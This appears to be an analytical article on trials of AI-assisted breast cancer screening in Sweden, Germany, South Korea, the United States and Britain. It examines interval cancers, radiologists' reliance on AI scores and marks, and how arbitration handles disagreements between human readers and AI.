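The fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% in the Nottingham experiment applied only to cancers the AI had missed, so it cannot show whether AI would help or harm a screening programme overall. Since 2021, radiologists in Sweden, Germany, South Korea and the United States have used AI aids while screening hundreds of thousands of women. Of the four studies described here, only the Swedish one assigned women at random, and only it has reported how many interval cancers followed.

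### One reader or two in Sweden

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

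The software was Transpara, which radiologists also used in the eye-tracking study that Gommers led. It gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination and whether they could see its marks.

| AI risk score | Radiologists reading | Score available to them | Marks available to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Yes | No |
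| 8–9 | One | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes | Yes |

The radiologists knew which group each woman was in and could see the score and any marks while they read. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

About 90% of the examinations in the AI group had only one reading by a radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 women, that means 90 examinations read once and the ten highest-scoring examinations read twice, or 110 readings instead of 200 with double reading. This 45% reduction is close to the 44.3% reduction in workload in the trial.

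A cancer that the AI fails to recognise will probably get a low score. If the score is 7 or below, the cancer is left unmarked and only one radiologist reads the images, with a reassuring score beside them. In the control group, two people would look for the same cancer without a score suggesting that the woman is well. If each of the ten score levels contains about a tenth of the women, a single radiologist read unmarked mammograms for roughly 70% of the AI group.

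### Interval cancers as a test for harm

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had given rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance.

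As with CAD, radiologists using AI could detect more cancers overall while missing more of those the software leaves unmarked. Interval cancers can reveal these misses, because a woman whose cancer the radiologist missed may find a lump before her next screening. MASAI's researchers counted interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

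| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Number of interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 2 cm or locally advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Any subtype except luminal A, which has the best outlook | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

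The trial had a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that screening with AI would pass if the confidence interval excluded an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly passed. A large increase in interval cancers is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth.

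The 12% fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, called it a "clinically relevant improvement" in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), which is more than the trial established. The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity improved consistently across age groups and breast densities, and it improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

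### Gains and losses inside one total

The interval cancer rates and sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of this imbalance may be chance. Otherwise, the control group probably had dozens more undetected cancers. Some would appear at the next screening, and others might grow so slowly that they never caused symptoms.

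If the control group also had 420 cancers, its sensitivity was about 62% instead of 73.8%. The AI group's sensitivity of 80.5% could also be too high, because a slow-growing cancer that the AI scored as 3 and the single radiologist overlooked would not be counted among the 82 interval cancers. Results from the next round of screening would help show how many such cancers there were.

Gains and losses could also offset each other among the cancers that were diagnosed. If AI prevented 30 interval cancers by marking tumours but caused 19 by reassuring radiologists or removing the second reader, the total would fall by 11, as it did.

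Earlier tests suggest that the software could have reduced interval cancers by more than the observed fall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. At that rate, it would have flagged about 46 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. If radiologists had recalled all those women and made no new mistakes, interval cancers would have fallen by half. Perhaps radiologists in the AI group dismissed many correct marks, as earlier readers did with CAD, or new misses offset some of the benefit. Chance may also explain part of the shortfall, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 37 fewer interval cancers to about 15 more in a group of this size.

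A breakdown of interval cancers by AI score would help to settle this. Gommers and colleagues list sensitivity by age, breast density and cancer type among the secondary outcomes for the final analysis, but nothing by score or mark. Researchers could run Transpara on the control group's mammograms and then compare interval cancer rates between the two groups among women who scored 7 or below. Because the trial assigned women at random, the low-scoring women in each group should be similar, and a higher rate in the AI group would suggest harm where there were no marks.

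Such a comparison would still not separate the effect of the low score and missing marks from the effect of losing the second reader. That would require a third group, in which one radiologist read the low-scoring examinations without knowing the score. The comparison could also detect only a large effect, because with about 46 interval cancers among the low-scoring women in each group, the confidence interval would run from about a third fewer cancers to about 50% more.

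Miranda Gómez questions how far the MASAI results apply elsewhere, because the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. Experience matters for unmarked cancers because less experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often in the laboratory. There might therefore be more harm than in MASAI if a programme gave them most of the single readings.

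### Examinations labelled normal in Germany

The German PRAIM study breaks down cancers by AI result, but only those found at screening. The study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference, the German form of arbitration, decided whether to recall the woman.

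Before the reading, the software, Vara MG, labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. These covered 56.7% of all women. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the images without help from the software. If the radiologist judged them normal, an alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining examinations had neither a label nor an alert.

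Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other might have found some of these cancers alone. Eisemann and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (5.7–30.8). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

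The researchers acknowledge that the normal label "may exploit automation bias" and so reduce unnecessary recalls. But if the label reassures radiologists about healthy women, it will also reassure them about women whose cancers the software missed. The software also labelled the control group's examinations, so women with the same label can be compared across the two groups. The rates in this table are calculated from the published counts.

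| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations labelled normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 of these | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found among these | 20 | 25 |
| Examinations not labelled normal | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Recalls per 1,000 of these | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 of these | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 16 fewer cancers among the examinations labelled normal than the roughly 36 expected at the control group's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen.

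This is what one would expect if the label made radiologists miss cancers, but the recall figures do not clearly support that explanation. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women labelled normal than radiologists in the control group did. However, they recalled more women overall, and the increase was smaller among women labelled normal (13%) than among the others (31%). These raw figures partly reflect which radiologists chose to use the AI.

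Radiologists also chose which examinations to read in the AI viewer, and they could see the normal label in the worklist before they decided. Some used the viewer for all the examinations labelled normal and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the normal label, compared with 53.3% in the control group, and the control group had a higher proportion of women with cancer.

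Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data so that the groups matched on the label and on the radiologists who had read the examinations. They repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, which suggests that the adjustment worked for the overall detection rate. The counts of 20 and 25 cancers were not adjusted in this way.

Switching software could have produced that gap without anyone missing a cancer. A radiologist might open an examination in the AI viewer, see it labelled normal, notice something worrying and report it in the other software, which had better tools for suspicious cases. If the second radiologist did not use the AI either, the woman's cancer would count towards the control group. It would take only a few such cases to produce the gap, because it is about 16 cancers.

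These counts also exclude cancers that both radiologists missed. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the small number of cancers found among examinations labelled normal could mean that the label was usually right or that radiologists missed some of the cancers in those examinations.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. The examinations labelled normal may have been easier to read, or the label may have led radiologists to search them less. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations because they could not measure reading times in the control group.

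They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. The AI group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers but avoided 1,905 recalls, and its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's. If the label made the radiologists search less, however, careful reading could find more than these 20 cancers, and a programme that relied on this figure would underestimate the value of reading these examinations.

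### Korean radiologists who decided first

In the South Korean AI-STREAM study, radiologists read each mammogram without AI, then again with AI before making a final decision. *The AI-STREAM Study*, an account published by Springer Nature, gives results for 24,543 women aged 40 and over. Korean screening uses one reader, so there was no second reader to catch what the first missed. The software came from Lunit, whose product the Nottingham researchers later tested.

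General radiologists, who had less experience with mammograms, read the same examinations in a separate simulation. The table combines counts and recall rates from CancerNetwork's *AI-Assisted Mammography Screenings Show Preliminary Detection Improvement* and Hall's *Multicenter Mammography Study Shows Greater Than 10 Percent Increase* (2025).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by breast radiologists | 123 | 140 |
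| Women they recalled | 4.48% | 4.53% |
| Cancers found by general radiologists | 95 | 120 |
| Women they recalled | 6.31% | 6.89% |

The breast radiologists found 17 more cancers with almost no change in recalls. Detection improved more among general radiologists, but they also recalled more healthy women, which the researchers attribute to less confidence and greater reliance on the AI. Radiologists who rely more on the AI may also be more easily reassured when it marks nothing, but the published totals do not show whether that happened.

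*Breast Cancers Detected and Missed by AI-CAD* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the breast radiologists' readings, counted 148 cancers after a year of follow-up. The AI missed 15 of them, and the radiologists recalled 12 of those 15 women, so at most three cancers could have been missed because the AI left them unmarked. The radiologists using AI also missed five cancers that it had detected, for a total of eight.

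So the radiologists withdrew a correct recall on at most three of the 15 cancers the AI missed, and possibly on none. This is a much smaller loss than in Nottingham, where the typical reader lost about 45% of the recalls made unaided. Both studies displayed areas that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a different threshold does not explain the contrast. The Korean radiologists may have lost fewer recalls because they made a decision before seeing the AI's output. The Nottingham researchers had also deliberately chosen cases that the AI got wrong.

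The limit applies only to recalls that radiologists made and then withdrew. As in sequential studies of CAD, it leaves out any cancers they missed because they searched less carefully the first time. The count of 15 cancers is also incomplete, because it includes cancers missed by both the radiologist and the AI only if they were found within a year, and Korean women normally wait two years for their next screening. Full follow-up would probably reveal more cancers that the AI missed, and the share of them that radiologists caught would probably be lower than 12 in 15. The researchers expect to publish results from the national cancer registry after 2026.

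Madden Yee reports in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* that the cancers the AI missed were more common in dense breasts. One reason the researchers gave for the misses is that the AI, unlike a radiologist, did not compare the images with earlier mammograms. The lack of a mark from such a program is therefore weak evidence against cancer in an area that looks suspicious because it has changed since the last screening.

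### General radiologists in the United States

The July 2026 report in *Radiology*, a separate study from AI-STREAM, also compared general radiologists with breast specialists, but its radiologists were American and used different software. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes results from 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who used a DeepHealth product. The study's lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth.

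The general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they had the AI and 4.99 with it. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. The specialists found 4.76 per 1,000 with the AI, which was not a significant change.

Part of the gain may have come from a second person's review. When the AI found an examination suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast imaging expert reviewed the examination. DeepHealth calls this a Safeguard Review. It can catch cancers that the AI detects and the first radiologist dismisses, but not cancers that both miss, because the expert never sees those examinations.

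The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could have affected the results. According to an earlier conference abstract, *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, the first ran from September 2021 to May 2022 and the second from August to December 2022. General radiologists read 235,272 examinations in the first period and 130,539 in the second. They used older CAD in the first period, so the baseline does not show how well they would have done without software. If missing CAD marks were already leading them to overlook cancers, the baseline would include those missed cancers.

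Pesapane compares this study with the Nottingham one and argues that the human reader accounts for their opposite results. A simpler explanation is that the two results cover different cancers. The Nottingham study found a loss among cancers the AI had missed, while the American gain was an average over all the cancers found. The American researchers had no data on interval cancers, so they could not tell whether general radiologists using AI missed more of the unmarked cancers.

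## AI as an independent second reader

In the trials in Sweden, Germany, South Korea and the United States, radiologists saw at least some of the AI's output before making their final decision. A programme with double reading can avoid this by using the AI as an independent second reader, whose result the human reader sees only after deciding. Either reader can flag an examination as suspicious enough to consider recall. If neither does, the woman waits for her next invitation. If only one does, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both have flagged.

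### What happens to a cancer the AI does not flag

The first reader does not see the AI's output, so the AI's failure to flag a cancer cannot reassure them. But if the first reader also misses the cancer, nobody else looks at the images. In ordinary double reading, a second person would have searched them.

If the first reader flags the cancer, the disagreement goes to arbitration. The arbitrators see that a colleague was suspicious and that the AI marked nothing, and the missing mark may reassure them as it can reassure a reader. With this design, one fewer person searches the images, and a missing mark may influence the arbitrators instead of the first reader.

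A first reader who never sees the AI's output could still rely on it to catch cancers they miss, as Du-Crow and colleagues suspected readers do with CAD. The reader might instead search harder because no other person will look. The studies described below cannot show which happens, because in all of them the first reader worked in a programme where a second person also read the mammograms.

### ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm

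The main prospective test is the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues ran at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022 and reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists and Lunit's AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's scores and marks during this consensus discussion, the Swedish form of arbitration.

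Nearly every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could count the cancers that each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion and found.

| | Two radiologists | First radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

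One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. The trial was designed to show only that detection would not fall by more than 15%.

The AI did not flag 23 of the 269 cancers. The totals imply that the first radiologist flagged 15 of those 23 and that only the second radiologist flagged the other 8. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would therefore have missed those 8 cancers and found 19 that neither radiologist had flagged.

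The loss could be larger in a programme that actually had only one human reader. The second radiologist probably also flagged some of the 15 cancers that the first radiologist caught, and the consensus panel would have known that both were suspicious. Without the second radiologist, the panel would have seen one human flag and a negative AI result. Dembrower and colleagues credit the radiologist and AI with all 15 cancers, but the panel might have dismissed some of them on that evidence.

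The researchers planned a 23-month follow-up, which could reveal cancers that were dismissed in the consensus discussion or missed by all three readers. Interval cancers will not show which combination of readers is safer, because all the women went through the same process.

### How the Stockholm panels treated disagreements

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of 54,991 women in the trial, which shows how recall decisions depended on who had flagged the examination.

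| Flagged by | Share of these women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

When one radiologist flagged an examination, the panel was nearly three times as likely to recall the woman if the AI had flagged it too. The AI's result may have influenced the panel, but examinations that both a radiologist and the AI flag probably look more suspicious to other readers.

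The last column shows how informative a missing AI flag was. Panels recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, but only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. They recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but more than a fifth of those recalled had cancer. Dembrower's team suggested that panels rely less on an AI's suspicion than on a colleague's, and so may recall too few of the women whom only the AI flags. In the 2023 paper, they had written that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing wrong nudged panels towards a negative decision.

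A panel that gave the AI more weight might well find more cancers overall, but it would probably also dismiss more of the cancers that the AI does not flag. In the 2023 results, 855 women whom the AI had not flagged were recalled, and 23 of them had cancer. Never recalling such women, as in the column for AI alone, would spare 832 of them an unnecessary recall but miss all 23 cancers.

### Google's AI in British screening

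Two companion studies published in March 2026 tested Google's AI on mammograms from the screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In the larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, most of whom had attended in 2015 or 2016. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening three years later, many of which nobody could have seen on the original images.

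On this broad count of 2,001 cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the reader. For the 876 cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%, so it left about 76 unflagged.

Kelly and colleagues also compared pairs of readers before any arbitration. The first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had not, but missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. Of those 40, 35 were invasive or high-grade in situ cancers, so most were clinically important.

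The AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers. According to Kelly and colleagues, it marked the actual tumour in 58% of those, so it both flagged and located about one in seven interval cancers. Google's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) and Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* (O'Hare) both give the 25% figure without mentioning that the AI often marked the wrong place.

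The number of cancers left unflagged also depends on the AI's threshold, and a threshold that suits old images may not suit new ones. When the researchers ran the AI silently at 12 London sites over the winter of 2023–24, it at first flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the thresholds on images from about eight years earlier, and some sites had since changed their mammography machines. The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks. A shift that made the AI flag fewer women would leave more cancers unflagged. Staff could see the drop in its recall rate, but they would need years of follow-up to learn how many of the unflagged women had cancer.

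### Adding arbitration

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested how people would settle disagreements with the AI, which Kelly and colleagues had not done. Their study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, covered 45,602 women at two of the services. It compared the decisions that the first and second readers had made in ordinary screening with those of the first reader and the AI. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it under each centre's rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged.

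The arbitrators looked first at the mammogram and any earlier images. They then saw the paperwork with the human opinions and, in the AI cases, the areas the AI had outlined, but no scores. For the results before arbitration, the researchers counted a cancer as found if either reader in the pair had flagged it.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | First reader and AI, before arbitration | First reader and AI, after |
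|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 352 cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, 235 cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because these are the cancers the two human readers had found. After arbitration, overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (−0.7 to 3.2). This met the trial's test, which allowed a loss of up to 5 points. Recall was 3.9% with the AI and 4.2% without it.

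Replacing the second reader with AI cut the number of first and second readings by 46%, even though two people would still have to read the 8.7% of examinations that the AI could not process, such as those of women with breast implants. But the number of arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

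Most of the AI's advantage disappeared at arbitration. A human reader with the AI as second reader flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, while two human readers flagged 51. The arbitrators recalled 31 of the 124 women and 21 of the 51 (counts calculated from the percentages). Warren and colleagues concluded that using the AI as second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

### Cancers that only one side flagged

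The published percentages also make it possible to work out what happened to the cancers the AI did not flag. All the counts in this table are calculated from those percentages, except the totals and the number of cases in which arbitrators overruled the AI.

| | Cancers found at the original screening | Interval and next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 352 | 371 |
| AI flagged | 332 | 105 |
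| Arbitrators overruled the AI | 13 | 80 |
| AI did not flag | 20 | 266 |
| First reader flagged these unaided | 17 | 19 |
| Arbitrators recalled the woman | 6 | 6 |

Of the 36 women whose cancers the first reader flagged and the AI did not, the arbitrators recalled 12. The results are more worrying for cancers found at the original screening. In ordinary practice, the screening service had recalled all 17 of these women whom the first reader flagged and the AI did not. With the AI as second reader, the arbitrators dismissed 11 of them.

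The missing AI flag may have persuaded the study's arbitrators to dismiss the 11 cancers, but other explanations are possible. In ordinary screening, the second reader had probably flagged some of these cancers too, so for those the original decision-makers had two human opinions in favour of recall, while the arbitrators had only one. The arbitrators were also different people and may have judged the same evidence differently. When they reviewed cases with two human opinions and no AI, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the service had originally found, and some of the 11 may be among those 26. A direct test would show one set of arbitrators the first reader's opinion alone and another set the same opinion with the AI's unmarked images.

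The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, though the AI had often marked the wrong area. Expert readers had outlined the true position of the cancer in 84 of these cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked only other areas, so arbitrators who dismissed those marks were correct about the areas marked. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one.

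Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms available, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. An arbitrator who sees that a marked area has not changed for three years has a reason to dismiss it, which this AI could not take into account because it does not use earlier images. False alarms must also have made the AI harder to believe when it was right, since all but about 600 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

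Other groups have reached the same conclusion from different data. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch-led study in which one human reader and an AI found more cancers than two human readers, regardless of breast density. The researchers called for an effective way to resolve disagreements between the reader and the AI. A 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled six studies of various designs and found no consistent effect on recall. It attributes the differences more to the threshold and the handling of disagreements than to the algorithm.

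### Which cancers modern AI misses

Replacing a second reader with AI is safest if the first reader is good at finding the cancers the AI misses, so it matters what those cancers look like. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean series of 1,097 invasive cancers in 1,082 women diagnosed between 2014 and 2020. Sung Eun Song and her colleagues ran a commercial AI on the mammograms and counted a cancer as missed if the AI had not marked its location. The AI missed 14%, or about 154.

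The missed cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade. They were more common in dense breasts and in places outside the usual areas of breast tissue. The AI had the highest miss rate for hormone receptor-positive cancers, which are about 70% of all breast cancers and often have subtle signs. It did better on HER2-positive cancers, which often come with calcifications, and on triple-negative cancers, which tend to form a more solid mass.

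Radiologists judged that 62% of the 154 cancers the AI missed, about 95, had signs that warranted action. Song said that radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154. They had therefore found roughly 100.

Studies with fewer cases have also found that AI tends to miss smaller cancers than human readers do. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) selected 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. Calcifications were somewhat less common in the cancers the AI missed, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

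*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports similar findings from more than 31,000 American examinations. The cancers that the AI missed were commonly small, with no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers, led by Iris Chen, concluded that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result when women return every year. In Britain, where women are invited every three years, a small cancer has three times as long to grow before the next invitation. The study also compared the AI with radiologists but did not test how radiologists would use its output, so it does not show that they would still catch these cancers after learning to trust low-risk results.

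Estimates of how often humans and AI miss the same cancers depend heavily on which cancers the researchers count. In Stockholm, the first radiologist flagged 15 of the 23 cancers that the AI did not (65%), close to the two-thirds in the Korean series. But the Stockholm count includes only cancers that somebody found. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which counted all cancers that emerged within 39 months, the first reader flagged 36 of the 286 that the AI did not (13%).

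Many of those 286 were probably invisible at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 19, and an AI had given 12 of those a low-risk score. The AI did better on the 27 with at least a minimal sign, but it still gave 7 of them a low-risk score.

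Song recommends that radiologists look at the AI's output first, then carefully re-examine dense tissue, distortions, faint calcifications and areas outside the main breast tissue. The list is useful because these are the areas where a missing mark is least reassuring. The order is harder to justify, because the output may reassure readers just before they need to search most carefully.

### Comparing the designs

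The chance of finding a cancer that the AI misses depends on how many people search for it and whether they have seen the AI's output. The table applies results from two studies to four arrangements. In the Nottingham reader study of cancers an AI had missed, the median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In Taplin's experiment with older software, radiologists found 37% of visible unmarked cancers unaided and 30% when they could see the marks. The table leaves out arbitration and counts a cancer as found if any reader flags it.

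| People who read the mammogram | Found, Nottingham figures | Found, Taplin's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers who do not see the output | 71–92% | 37–60% |
| One reader who does not see it, with AI as independent second reader | 71% | 37% |
| Two readers who see it | 39–63% | 30–51% |
| One reader who sees it | 39% | 30% |

The lower end of each range assumes that the second reader misses every cancer the first one misses. The upper end assumes that their errors are unrelated, so two unaided readers in Nottingham would both miss 29% × 29%, or about 8%, of cancers. The true figure lies between the two because readers find the same cancers difficult. The calculation of joint misses in the ImageChecker trial showed this for a reader and software.

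The order of the rows is more informative than the values, which are not forecasts. The Nottingham figures come from 14 cancers in a test set, and part of the fall to 39% may have had causes other than the AI. If seeing the output does any harm, two unaided readers do at least as well as one, and one unaided reader does better than one who sees the output. The last row is the arrangement for most women in MASAI, where a single radiologist read the low-risk examinations with the score available.

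The order of the two middle rows could reverse. On the Nottingham figures, one reader who does not see the output does better than two who do. The output did less harm in Taplin's figures, so two readers who see it could do better there if they tend to miss different cancers. A programme choosing between these arrangements would need to know how strongly its AI influences readers and how often its readers miss the same cancers.

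Arbitration could alter the ordering further. When two human readers flag the same cancer, many centres recall the woman without further discussion. When AI is the second reader, every cancer that it misses and the human reader catches is a disagreement, so an arbitrator could dismiss it. If arbitrators recalled only 6 in 17 of these women, as they did for the cancers found at screening in the study by Warren and colleagues, the 71% in the table would fall to about 25%, below the figure for one reader who sees the output. Seventeen cancers are far too few to establish such a rate, but the advantage of keeping the first reader unaware of the AI's result clearly depends on how arbitrators respond to that result.

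### Keeping the second person for some mammograms

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested ways to use AI while keeping more of the human reading. They followed 10,889 women in Scotland's Grampian region, all of whom had ordinary double reading while an AI called Mia ran in the background. When Mia flagged a woman the readers had not recalled, one or more people reviewed her mammogram again.

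There were 1,345 such reviews, and they led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. Arbitrators had already considered four of these 11 women and decided not to recall them. The extra reviews increased the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11%. Used this way, the AI can only add recalls. The readers finish before anyone sees the AI's result, so a cancer that the AI does not flag gets the same attention as it would have without AI.

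The researchers also simulated a work-saving arrangement in which the AI replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both judged the mammogram normal. Whenever the first reader flagged something, a second person still read the mammogram. This helps when the first reader catches a cancer that the AI misses, because a human colleague gives an opinion before the case reaches arbitration. It does not help when both the first reader and the AI miss the cancer.

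At one threshold, this arrangement would have kept all 106 cancers that double reading found and cut readings by 37%. Another version, in which the AI also replaced the second reader when both it and the first reader favoured recall, would have lost one cancer and cut readings by 44%. With only 106 cancers, the true loss rate could still be about 3 in 100 even when none were lost in the simulation. Results on interval cancers will take three years, and a simulation cannot show whether first readers would search differently if they knew that a second person might not read the images.

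Combining the first of these arrangements with the extra reviews would have raised detection by 10% and cut readings by up to 31%, with almost no change in recalls. It therefore seems possible to get much of the benefit for cancers the AI flags without sending every disagreement straight to arbitrators who have only one human opinion to consider.

### What screening programmes allow

The NHS programme requires two human readers for each mammogram, Kelly and colleagues reported in March 2026. Before a British service could replace its second reader with AI in routine screening, the programme would have to change its national guidelines and its computer system, which at the time of the study could not record an AI's results automatically. Some services elsewhere in Europe already use AI routinely, including the screening programme in the Danish Capital Region and some clinics in Hungary, according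 to de Vries and colleagues.

Evidence that could change the British rule will come largely from the planned EDITH trial. Fiona Gilbert, who led CADET II and worked on both NHS studies, told O'Hare that the arbitration results would help EDITH's researchers decide how to handle cases in which the AI flags a mammogram and a person thinks it is normal. To catch cancers the AI leaves unmarked, they will also need a rule for cases in which the person is suspicious and the AI has marked nothing.
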